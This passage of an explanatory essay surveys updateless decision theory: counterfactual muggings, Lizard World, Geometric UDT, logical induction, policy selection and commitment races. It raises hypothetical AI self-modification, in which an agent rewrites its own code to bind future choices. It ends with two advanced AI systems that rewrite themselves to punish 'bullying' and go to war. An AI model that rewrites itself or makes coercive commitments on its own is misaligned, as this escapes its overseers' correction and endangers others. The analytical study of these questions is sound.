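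Another commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an updateful agent could also have a silly prior. It might never eat an apple because it believes that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward it after death for abstaining. Demski replied that evidence can count against an updateful agent's silly beliefs, and that people can correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. Neither method reduces a hypothesis's weight in the prior, which is all that an updateless agent uses. Evidence wouldn't help with the apple belief, because a god who never intervenes leaves no evidence either way. But Lizard World makes a prediction that is plainly false on Earth, and the updateless agent still acts on it.

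### One coin, every week

In Demski's other example, an agent pays Omega $100 after a coin lands tails. A week later Omega comes back and asks for another $100 based on the same toss. It says it will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 in each week that the agent would have paid after tails.

The policy of paying for k weeks is worth

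0.5 × $10,000k − 0.5 × $100k = $4,950k

so each additional week adds the same $4,950, and a UDT agent never stops paying. (Demski assumes that each dollar matters as much as the last, and discounts later weeks to keep the total finite.) After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 and received nothing.

If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the expected value after 100 weeks would also be $495,000. But the agent would lose money only if all 100 tosses landed tails, whereas with a single coin it has a 50% chance of losing money. An agent that maximises expected dollars under the prior is indifferent between the two games.

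Not everyone finds the single coin disturbing. One commenter compared it to an ordinary mugging in which Omega asks for payment in instalments. Another asked what repetition adds to a mugging with higher stakes, since the agent learns nothing relevant after the first week. Demski came to agree that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and now thinks Lizard World is the better example. In the coin example, the agent still knows after the hundredth payment that the coin once had an even chance of landing heads, so its prior was reasonable and the deal was a good one. But someone looking back at a prior that gave even odds of lizards would think it had been wrong from the start.

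### Two conditions for learning

To say what an agent that learns would do differently, Demski writes P₀ for its prior and P₁, P₂ and so on for the probabilities it would have if it updated on everything it observed up to each time. There are two proposed conditions:

- Learning-UDT: for each n, there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent obeys UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases monotonically without bound.

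Learning-UDT is very demanding because n can be zero. The agent must eventually take actions that are best under P₀ and also under every later Pₙ. This is impossible in the weekly mugging, where paying is always best under P₀ and refusing is always best under any Pₙ that includes the result of the toss. An agent can therefore be sure of meeting the condition only if its prior excludes such situations. Demski leaves open whether a prior could let ordinary UDT satisfy the condition and still be rich enough for the agent to learn that it faces a counterfactual mugging.

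Eventual Learning puts no such restriction on the prior, but it requires the agent to give up some trades that looked good at the start. Suppose an agent always uses the probabilities it would have had a year ago. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, then by the second year these probabilities reflect how Omega behaves but not this week's result, and the agent pays. If Omega keeps using the first coin, the agent pays for a year and then stops. It also stops taking the lizards into account a year after it first sees that it is on Earth.

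By the standard of P₀, the agent loses $4,950 each week it refuses to pay. By the same standard, it would also lose in a one-off mugging if Omega announced the result of the toss and waited two years before asking for the money. A longer delay in updating the prior would prevent more of these losses but leave the agent under the lizards' influence for longer. The definition doesn't specify how long the delay should be, and even allows f(t) = t, which describes an ordinary updateful agent. Demski intends something slower, but doesn't present Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. Demski uses it to show that UDT can fail to learn, although the usual arguments for UDT assume that an agent has somehow learned which problem it faces.

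### The incentive to stop learning

In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic objects that any updating gives the agent a reason to modify itself. For example, the agent with the one-year delay judges by P₀ during its first year and can foresee that it will later stop paying. Since it values each of those later payments at $4,950, it would like to bind itself to pay forever. If it can rewrite its own code, it will do so before it learns anything.

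Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would choose not to modify itself either. Such a proof is called a "tiling" theorem because it shows that an agent would build successors that reason as it does. A UDT agent with a broad prior might well modify itself out of ignorance. If people can see that UDT has a problem with learning, a rational agent should be able to see it too.

One commenter argued that the conjecture is probably false for the updateless version of EDT. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to program an AI to take some action in 1,000 years. The engineer's decision is mostly correlated with other humans' decisions. If the AI instead makes the decision itself at that point, its choice is mostly correlated with those of other advanced AIs. An agent may therefore prefer to settle a question now rather than leave it to a later self with the same prior, because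 the two decisions would be evidence about different things.

Demski answered that tiling results usually have to assume that the world responds only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrives at it, and that this assumption would rule out the example. The commenter agreed that it probably would, but considered it a big assumption.

This exchange weakens the critic's argument but doesn't solve the problem for the agent with the one-year delay. That agent certainly has a reason to modify itself, whereas UDT agents only might. It will keep learning only if it can't bind itself or has some reason not to trust P₀ when binding looks best under P₀.

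The alternative is to keep UDT and use a prior that limits how much one possible world can depend on the agent's conduct in another. The critic says that anyone who does this must explain why the limit holds in reality, or else admit to recommending a delusion. Demski concedes that lizards and endless muggings are possible, but compares the limit to a common assumption about learning agents, that no early mistake is irreversible. Nobody thinks that assumption is strictly true, but without it an agent could not safely explore. Demski also suggests that an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many dependencies between worlds at a time, which might impose a limit anyway.

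Another commenter thought no general solution was possible, because somebody might punish an agent for any update, so it cannot tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski replied that an agent could pay in some muggings and refuse in others, gaining part of the benefit of each approach. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the agent must still either pay or refuse in any single mugging. A third proposal was to keep the prior for physical facts, such as a coin toss, and to update on logical ones, such as a digit of pi.

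### Whether an agent must trust its own prior

Demski's critic also argues that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior, which is by definition its best description of reality. Suppose Alice gives a coin an even chance of having landed heads, and will pay a penalty equal to the square of her error. If she states a probability of q, she expects a penalty of

0.5 × (1 − q)² + 0.5 × q² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

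which is lowest when q is 0.5. By her own calculation, every other number is worse. The critic cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein that draws a similar conclusion about beliefs in general, when an agent values them for the decisions they will lead to.

Demski points out that this only covers alternatives that Alice can write down in full. If Bob has looked at the coin, she should expect his probability to be better than hers, though she doesn't know what it is. Philosophers express this kind of trust with the reflection principle,

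P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y

which means that if Alice learned that Bob's probability for X was y, she would adopt y herself. She can trust her own future beliefs in the same way. So Alice's probabilities can be subjective without being the ones she would most like to use.

The critic accepts this but sees no need for a new prior, since Alice can treat Bob's probability as one more observation. Demski answers that Alice would need to represent all the beliefs Bob might have, which could be impossible if his mind is as large as hers. But Demski worries that this answer makes UDT sound like an ideal that agents fail to reach only because they lack computing power, and so offers another thought experiment.

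Suppose people have discovered exactly what they value and can build a machine that runs UDT, but still have to give it a prior. The critic wants it to have the human prior. A broader prior would make the machine sacrifice things on Earth for worlds people don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it turn down trades people would want. But people don't know exactly what their prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to P₁ and P₂, and the machine will be able to work out which is right. If P₁ is right, a machine that stayed updateless about which is right might cause a catastrophe. The critic agrees that the machine should update on this question.

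A commenter thought that ordinary UDT could handle this without the agent replacing its prior. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another will cost whoever opens it $10,000, and a long computation will reveal which is which. If a UDT agent has time to do the computation, it will do it and open the one with $100. If it doesn't have time, it will open neither, since a random choice would lose $4,950 on average.

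Demski replied with an example in which a machine must find out whether people value puppies or rainbows. It starts with even odds and will soon see evidence that shows which they value. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine's best policy is to look at the evidence and make whatever people want, which is worth 95 on average, so it behaves as an updateful machine would.

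But people might also care about what happens in worlds other than their own. Suppose that if they value puppies, they want puppies just as much in the possible world where people value rainbows, and vice versa. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours". Making what people want in each world is still worth 0.5 × (90 + 100) = 95, but making rainbows everywhere is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. The UDT machine therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that people value puppies. Lizard World has the same structure, except that one world affects another through the lizards' reward rather than the agent's values.

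Demski concludes that people are in the machine's position, still working out which prior they should endorse, and that they should update as they learn more about this. (A proposal called open-minded updatelessness also lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities.) A prior endorsed on reflection would let an agent disregard the lizards on the grounds that they never deserved half of its credence. However, the agent reflects after it has seen Earth, so it may struggle to separate the judgement that lizards were always implausible from the knowledge that there are none.

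The same difficulty arises with Omega's coin. If the best prior were the most accurate one, an agent that reflected after the toss would endorse a prior that gave tails probability 1, and would refuse to pay. To justify paying, it has to hold that one half was the right probability for heads even though the coin landed tails. Demski accepts that this requires a standard for priors beyond accuracy, and suggests calling a toss fair if it belongs to a sequence of tosses that land heads about half the time and show no pattern the agent could exploit. But the toss also belongs to the sequence of tosses that Omega has announced as tails, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing which sequence to use.

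Kosoy doesn't think there is a single correct prior. In her view, agents with a given prior tend to do well in universes drawn from that prior, and no prior is best in every universe. For example, suppose prior X gives Omega a 90% chance and gives a 10% chance to No-mega, who pays $10,000 to those who would have refused Omega. Prior Y gives the reverse. An agent with prior X pays Omega, and an agent with prior Y refuses. In universes drawn from X, the payer averages $4,455 and the refuser $1,000. In universes drawn from Y, the payer averages $495 and the refuser $9,000.

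Evolution gives us a reason to expect creatures to start with credences that roughly suit their surroundings, because those with very unsuitable credences would have left fewer descendants. This tells us less about a machine, whose designer can give it any prior. Kosoy proposes that an AI learn its user's prior, starting from some intuitively appealing measure of simplicity, and she claims that different reasonable measures will lead to similar results. She was answering Wei Dai, who had said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior in her theory were merely subjective or arbitrary. Her claim is more convincing for updateful machines, which can correct a poor start, than for machines that keep trading between worlds at the original odds.

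### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and a pseudonymous researcher, Diffractor, with the idea of treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a negotiation and choosing a policy that is fair to all of them, instead of maximising their weighted average. John Nash's solution to bargaining problems chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

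Demski imagines that an agent has $500 and that Omega will visit it five times about the same coin. The two parties are the agent after heads and the agent after tails, and each would have $0 without an agreement.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
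| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest if the agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximised the average would pay all five times. But this assumes that both parties start from $0. An agent that refused Omega would keep its $500. Compared with refusing, each payment is a loss for the agent after tails, and the agent after heads has nothing to offer in return. Demski acknowledges this difficulty and vaguely suggests that the payments might be part of some larger bargain.

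*Geometric UDT*, an essay that Demski published the following year, turns the idea into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses h and works out what an updateful agent would do, which serves as the default if there is no agreement. It then chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all the hypotheses, of

E[U | π, h] − E[U | default, h]

The rule has to exclude policies that do worse than the default under even one hypothesis because, as one commenter noticed, two losses multiply to give a positive number.

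In the example with nosy neighbours, the default is to make puppies if people value puppies and rainbows if they value rainbows. This gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Neither can gain more without the other losing, so the machine keeps to the default and does what people want.

With different numbers, both hypotheses can gain. Suppose that in the world where people value puppies, the machine can produce 20 units of value by making puppies or 100 by making rainbows. In the world where people value rainbows, it can produce 50 with puppies or 60 with rainbows. Both hypotheses are nosy, so under the puppy hypothesis puppies count whichever world they are made in, and likewise for rainbows under the rainbow hypothesis.

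| Policy | Value if people want puppies | Value if people want rainbows | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people want in each world (default) | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Make rainbows everywhere | 0 | 160 | 80 |
| Make puppies everywhere | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Make what people want in the other world | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere. In each world, Geometric UDT makes what people want in the other one. It chooses this policy because the gains are 30 and 40, and no other policy, including any mixture of these four, has a product higher than 1,200. An ordinary UDT agent would choose the same policy if it gave the puppy hypothesis a probability between about 55% and 83%. Demski describes this as replacing the agent's honest prior with a fair one. The agent still maximises expected utility, but with probabilities that lead to a policy at least as good as the updateful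 default under every hypothesis.

A commenter objected that with nosy neighbours it is right to make rainbows everywhere, because if people would want their favourite thing in every world and rainbows are easier to make, the agent gains nothing by learning which world it is in. Demski answered that the 50% represents uncertainty about what people truly value, and that Geometric UDT does better by their true values, whatever those are. Geometric UDT does better only in comparison with the updateful default. In the original example, people who value rainbows would get 100 from Geometric UDT and 200 from a machine that made rainbows everywhere. Geometric UDT accepts a lower average to guarantee that neither group gets less than the default, and someone who cares only about the average has no reason to want that guarantee.

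The rule works poorly when hypotheses have opposing values. Demski points out that if one hypothesis gains exactly when another loses, no policy can benefit both, so the product is always zero and the rule is indifferent between the default and a policy that would help all the other hypotheses. If the prior is broad enough to include the exact opposite of every set of values, any policy that is better than the default for some hypotheses is worse for others. Demski suggests that a policy might only need to satisfy a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it is very likely to include human values.

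In Lizard World, the lizards reward agents that behave updatefully, so they already pay the full R under the default. If the agent paid Omega, it would gain $4,950 under the Earth hypothesis and lose R under the lizard hypothesis. Geometric UDT does not allow this trade, however small R is and however improbable the lizards are. Ordinary UDT, at odds of a million to one against the lizards, would pay Omega unless R exceeded $4.95 billion. Geometric UDT's rule therefore blocks every improvement on the default when lizards reward the default, although it does protect an agent on Earth from lizards who want it to do something worse than an updateful agent would.

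Even without lizards, what the agent does in counterfactual mugging depends on how it divides up its prior. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying always loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, the policy of paying gains $4,950 on average under it, so the agent pays. Demski offers a version that weights each hypothesis by its probability, to make the result depend less on the division, but paying still loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, whatever its weight.

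## How much to reason before fixing a policy

A new agent with a prior has not yet worked out everything that follows from it. The agent may be certain of the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Demski and Garrabrant use the term logical uncertainty for uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Standard probability theory does not allow for it, because the theory assigns probability 1 to every consequence of a belief held with certainty, however long the calculation would take. A real agent never works out all the consequences, so if it wants to judge its policies from the standpoint of its creation, it has to decide how much of its own reasoning that standpoint includes.

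### A coin made from a digit of pi

In the counterlogical mugging, Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. It tells the agent that the trillionth digit is odd and asks for $100. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid on hearing "odd". A coin could have landed the other way, but mathematics fixes the digit, so the alternative in which it is even is a contradiction.

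If q is the agent's probability at time 0 that the digit is even, the policy of paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, as it was for the coin. For an agent that has not computed the digit by time 0, q is one half and the policy is worth $4,950. For an agent that has computed it and found it odd, q is zero and the policy is worth −$100. The two agents may agree about every physical fact, want the same things, and differ only in how long they had been thinking when they chose.

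Hardly anyone wants to pay if Omega uses the first digit of pi after the decimal point, which is 1. Almost any agent able to understand the offer already knows that digit, so it has no earlier self that would have welcomed the deal. An agent that took seriously the possibility that the digit is even would also have to revise many other beliefs. For instance, the circumference of a wheel a metre across would have to be either less than 3.1 metres or at least 3.2. Changing the trillionth digit would have no such noticeable consequences. People can also easily think of that digit as one of a long run of digits, about half of which are even, and so treat it like a coin toss.

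But the two digits differ only in degree. Computers calculated the trillionth digit long ago, and a fast enough agent would know it as readily as a person knows the first.

Omega's procedure when the digit is even is also less clear than it is with a coin. Suppose Omega runs a copy of the agent, tells the copy that the digit is odd, and watches whether it pays. A copy that has computed the digit will know the announcement is false and conclude that it is inside Omega's test, where paying costs nothing. The agent could therefore adopt the policy of paying only when the announcement contradicts its own calculation. By the agent's beliefs at time 0, this policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. Omega could prevent this by corrupting the copy's calculation, but there are many ways to compute a digit of pi, and Omega would have to corrupt all of them.

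In a cleaner version, Omega makes its forecast early, while neither it nor the agent can compute the digit. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega pays $10,000 times the probability it assigned to the agent paying if the digit was odd. Nobody has to simulate a world with different arithmetic, and the policy of paying is again worth $4,950 if Omega can confidently predict it.

### Prices for unproved statements

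An agent that compares policies before it has finished reasoning needs probabilities for statements it can neither prove nor refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of long computations and about its own probabilities, and refines these probabilities over time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares them to stock prices. P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share in the sentence φ, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems over time.

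A logical inductor is a sequence of such prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that a share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and that the market keeps pricing "this digit is even" at 70 cents for digits it cannot yet compute. If half of those digits are even, a trader who sells the share every time will gain an average of 20 cents per digit, and its profits will grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 50 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Once deduction establishes whether a digit is even, the share's price moves to $1 or $0.

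According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), an inductor also trusts its own later prices, in an approximate version of the reflection principle:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The sign ≳ means "at least about". Sentences that refer to their own price are an exception. Let χ be the sentence "the later price of χ will be below p". If the inductor learns that the later price will be above p, it can infer that χ is false, despite that later price. But for ordinary sentences, an agent has good reason to let its later conclusions guide its actions.

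This is awkward for an updateless agent, because thinking longer is a kind of updating. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, a forum post, describes an attempt to avoid the problem, roughly by starting the agent without any axioms, and explains why it fails. The agent is updateless about which logical theory it is in, but the mugging requires updatelessness about computations. Any consistent axioms strong enough to compute a digit of pi give the same digit, so uncertainty about the axioms doesn't keep the agent uncertain about the digit.

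### Choosing after a short time

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise. The agent reasons for a short time, fixes a policy using the beliefs it has then, and lets the policy draw on whatever it works out afterwards. If the agent can run its inductor for n days in all, the procedure is:

1. Run the inductor to an early day m = f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n.
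2. Consider a set Π of policies, each of which is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action.
3. Choose the policy p in Π with the highest E_m[U | policy = p], the expected utility according to the prices of day m.
4. Run the inductor to day n, give the prices P_n to the chosen policy, and do what it returns.

For example, if f is the base-2 logarithm, an agent with a million days to reason would choose its policy after about 20 days and spend the rest working out the facts the policy depends on.

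In the full version, the market on day m may be unable to handle sentences about n, because n is too large, so the agent evaluates policies for an unspecified agent whose early day is m. The set of policies also has to grow slowly, because if it contained many policies with badly estimated values, the one that looked best would probably be one the market had overvalued. Finally, the agent occasionally picks a policy at random, using a rule that the early market cannot predict. Without this exploration, an agent offered a choice between $5 and $10 might believe that taking the $10 would cost it $10, never take it, and never learn that it was wrong.

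In the counterlogical mugging, the agent comes to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute by day m. It may well know the digit by day n, but it still pays because on day m it chose a policy of paying. So the agent only has to choose its policy before it learns the digit.

The procedure also deals with a problem for EDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming. She then sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, and pays. But if we compare the policies from before the letter, paying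 loses

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

on average, and refusing loses only $0.6 million. An agent that chooses its policy early enough refuses, since neither policy makes the scandal any less likely.

### Simulating the predictor

In some problems, more computing power makes an agent poorer. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can run an inductor for only 1,000 days, while the agent can run one for a million. The agent can repeat the predictor's reasoning and find out what she put in the opaque box before it chooses. If it then conditions on what it has found, it takes both boxes, just as it would if the boxes were transparent. The predictor cannot follow a million days of reasoning, but she can learn from similar cases that agents like this one take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

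An agent that fixes its policy on day 20 does better. The predictor can reproduce 20 days of reasoning, so she can work out which policy the agent chose and respond to it. On day 20 the agent does not know what she will predict, but it can see that a policy of one-boxing would lead her to fill the box. It chooses that policy and gets $1,000,000. It still has time to simulate her later, but the result would not change its choice.

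The best policy depends on exactly how she responds. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of about $1,000,050. If she instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by her probability that it will one-box, each percentage point of chance that the agent takes both boxes costs it $10,000 and gains it only $10, so it should always take one box.

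Demski describes a version in which the agent's existence is at stake. Someone wants an agent that plants flowers, gives it a more or less arbitrary utility function, and runs it only after checking that its code will lead it to plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but not as much as never having existed would. If the agent chooses its policy while it is still uncertain whether the creator will run it, it plants flowers. The same reasoning favours taking one box from the god who creates only one-boxers, but here the agent has to remain ignorant of its own existence through several days of thinking. If its designer includes axioms about the agent itself, or lets in data from its senses, the agent may infer that it exists before it has chosen a policy, and it then has no reason to plant.

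### When to stop

All of these results depend on a careful choice of f, which is one reason why Demski calls the method a "dirty trick". Suppose an agent needs 100 days of reasoning to form sensible beliefs about predictors, its predictor reasons for 1,000 days, and the digit of pi takes 10,000 days to compute. The consequences of fixing a policy on different days are then:

| Day | Beliefs about predictors | Newcomb with the weaker predictor | Counterlogical mugging |
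|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | unreliable | unpredictable | unpredictable |
| 500 | sensible | one box | pays |
| 5,000 | sensible | both boxes | pays |
| 50,000 | sensible | both boxes | refuses |

Here the agent can fix its policy on any day between 100 and 1,000. If the predictor reasoned for only 50 days, no day would be both late enough for sensible beliefs and early enough for one-boxing. The agent also doesn't start out with this table, and it would need to reason to find out how hard the digit is to work out and how long the predictor thinks.

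Demski's 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, points out that logical induction offers guarantees about what happens eventually but essentially none about beliefs at early times. An agent could in principle make up for this by choosing to think longer before settling on any other policy, but this only helps if its early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how bad they are. Ideally, those beliefs would already allow for everything that later computation might show, so that a policy chosen early would respond sensibly to all of it, but nobody had found beliefs like that.

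If f grows more slowly, the agent can pay in muggings that use easier digits. Demski considers this a trade-off, because an agent that pays for easier digits has to "accept crazier possibilities". An agent that gives even odds to the tenth digit of pi will be just as ignorant of many other facts that matter to its choice.

More reasoning can also help within a mugging. Suppose Omega offers $200 if a digit is even and asks for $100 if it is odd, and a quick calculation gives a hint about the digit that is right 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. Paying is worth $125 after an "even" hint and −$25 after an "odd" one, so an agent that pays only after an "even" hint averages $62.50. This assumes that Omega keeps the hint the same when it asks what the agent would have done with an odd digit. If Omega lets the hint change along with the digit, the same policy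 is worth only $12.50. An agent that already knows what Omega will ask should therefore work out everything that Omega's hypothetical question leaves fixed, and fix its policy before working out the rest.

To get around this problem, Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment on Demski's post that the agent look for muggings and similar problems at the beginning and decide at once what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo, another commenter, suggested adding a layer, so that the beliefs of day f(f(n)) determine how to use those of day f(n), which in turn determine how to use those of day n. If f is the logarithm and n is a million, an agent that had been thinking for about four days would make the first decision.

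Another problem arises for every f that keeps growing. In Demski's "Troll Bridge", an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge, so crossing would lead to 0. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that the claim is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0, and stays put except when it explores.

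Choosing a policy earlier only delays the discovery of this proof. However, Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. Christiano suggested examining a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wants to cross. Demski expected this trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least if prices jump to certainty when something is proved, but he agreed that the case needed checking.

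Even where the method succeeds, the agent cannot reconsider its policy afterward. The policy it chose might look for better policies and imitate them, but nothing guarantees this. Demski writes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that it would be more compelling if the agent could keep thinking about which policy to use while remaining consistent.

The post also argues more generally that someone outside a decision problem can see what would happen if different agents faced it, while the agent inside sees only the way things are. The agent can recover something like the outside view by going back to an early stage of its own reasoning, when its choice was still open. But each stage gives a different view of the problem, and nothing marks one of them as correct. If so, a problem such as Newcomb's with a weaker predictor has a different description for each amount of reasoning the agent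 might have done, rather than a single description from which the best policy follows.

### Updating on computations only

A simpler proposal is for the agent to update on everything it computes but remain updateless about what it observes. Such an agent still pays Omega when Omega flips an ordinary coin, and it never has a reason to fix its policy before it has finished thinking. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski leans toward this view, writing that being updateless still seems worthwhile for empirical matters but does not seem to make sense for logical ones.

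There is a principled case for treating logical and empirical uncertainty differently. Unlimited computing power would remove all of an agent's logical uncertainty, because a logical fact, such as a digit of pi, has only one possible value. It would not reveal how a coin landed, because both outcomes are logically consistent.

An agent that follows the proposal gives up the $4,950 that the policy of paying is worth in the counterlogical mugging. It also gives up nearly a million dollars in Newcomb's problem if it can simulate its predictor, because it then updates on what it computes about the box. These losses may matter little if such situations are rare. An agent that expected such a situation could also bind itself before doing the calculation, for example by building another agent to act in its place. But it would have to choose the commitment before thinking much about the problem,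 so it would again be relying on early beliefs.

It is also hard to say where computation ends and observation begins. Suppose one agent works out the trillionth digit for itself and another reads it off a calculator. The first refuses to pay because it computed the digit, while the second pays because it observed the digit, although both know the same fact. An agent too slow to compute the digit also pays, because it knows the digit only from Omega's announcement. Conversely, an agent that knew a physical coin's starting position and spin exactly could calculate how the coin would land, and would then treat the result as a computation and refuse. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued on more general grounds that there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world.

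Defenders can answer that the line is exact for a program, because anything that arrives through its input channel is an observation and anything it works out internally is a computation. This makes the rule precise, but then whether the agent pays depends on whether an engineer put the calculator inside the program or outside it. Demski suspects that logical and empirical uncertainty can't be cleanly separated, and is uncomfortable treating them so differently.

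Other agents may not respect the line either. An agent that keeps some logical question open while choosing its policy may be able to exploit rivals who respond to whatever they work out about it. The rule is therefore safest for an agent that can be very sure that everyone else follows it too, and that they have ways of cooperating that deter exploitation.

### Demski and Soto on logical updatelessness

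In 2023, Martín Soto reported in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he and Demski had spent several months trying to formalise logical updatelessness. They built the obvious versions of UDT on top of logical inductors and ran into some of the problems on Wei Dai's list. One was the difficulty of saying what would follow if a computation had a different result. Another was the danger that an agent maximising expected value by its early beliefs will rush into commitments.

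They did not find a rule for when to stop. In a later comment under Demski's 2017 post, Soto says that they had tried adding more layers of delegation, as Ngo suggested, and that the trade-off remained. Each extra layer better protects the agent from learning something too soon, but it also leaves the first decision to a more ignorant selector.

Soto argues that this was unavoidable. Demski had asked for a principled way to avoid the chaos of very early beliefs without acquiring knowledge that the agent would be better off ignoring. Soto thinks an agent with chaotic beliefs has simply updated on too little information, and one with unwanted knowledge has updated on too much. To find the right point between them, an agent would need to know which information it wants to use. It could know this only if it had already thought long and hard, and so had updated, or if it happened to start with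 the right prior. Soto does not prove this as a theorem, and the argument rules out only a method that works for every prior. Some values of f may work well for a particular agent in a particular kind of world, and Soto recommends studying the beliefs people actually have instead of looking for a general solution.

In a reply to Ngo, Demski similarly writes that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction are serious. An AI that ignores too many facts could hand control to beings that its makers do not think exist, like the lizards of Lizard World, while one that takes too many into account could miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere whose reasoning resembles its own.

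## Pressure to commit before others do

Omega follows a fixed rule, so an agent dealing with Omega only has to find the policy that does best against that rule. If the other party is also choosing a policy, its choice may depend on what it learns about the agent. Each side then has a reason to commit to a policy early, while it still knows little about the other.

### Chicken

Two drivers, Alice and Bob, are heading straight for each other. Each can dare (drive on) or yield (swerve). If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 0 and the one who yields gets −1. If both dare, they crash and get −10 each. If they tossed a coin to decide who yields, each would get −0.5 on average.

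Suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees her do it. She will now drive straight on whatever he does, so he gets −10 if he dares and −1 if he yields. He yields, and Alice gets 0. She has done better than the coin toss by destroying her own ability to swerve. But if Bob had thrown out his wheel first, Alice would have yielded. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash, although either driver would have won if the other had still been watching and able to swerve.

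*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) cites Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit whoever makes it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this works only if the other side believes the commitment. People often struggle to convince others that they have bound themselves, but a program may be able to do so by showing its code.

### The order in which agents learn

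Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalises from Chicken to any agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat whenever it expects to benefit. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat is made, giving in has better consequences than resisting. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Concern for reputation restrains them when the stakes are low, since a child who hands over her lunch money may attract more bullies. But if the stakes are high enough, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

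Which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose Bob studies Alice's source code on Monday and works out that she will commit to daring on Friday. If he hasn't yet settled his own policy, he will yield. Alice has effectively gone first because she will choose without having learned anything about him.

Kokotajlo writes that going updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". An agent that adopts the best policy according to its prior has fixed its response to every threat and offer it might receive. If others can predict it, they will adapt to that policy, so the agent has a strong incentive to commit to a policy before it learns what they will do. Just as the agent in the counterlogical mugging had to fix its policy before it computed a digit of pi, this agent has to fix its policy before it works out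 what its opponents are like, and they are under the same pressure.

In Kokotajlo's example of where this could lead, two advanced AI systems think about game theory for a while, and each then rewrites itself to punish anyone who bullies it. But they differ slightly on what counts as bullying. One objects to demands above what the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

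For example, suppose the two systems have 100 units to divide and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each 50, because an even split produces the largest product of gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is 66.7 for the first system and 33.3 for the second. If each commits to the standard that favours it, their claims add up to 116.7 units. Each regards the other's claim as bullying, and they go to war over a disagreement they might have settled if either could still reconsider.

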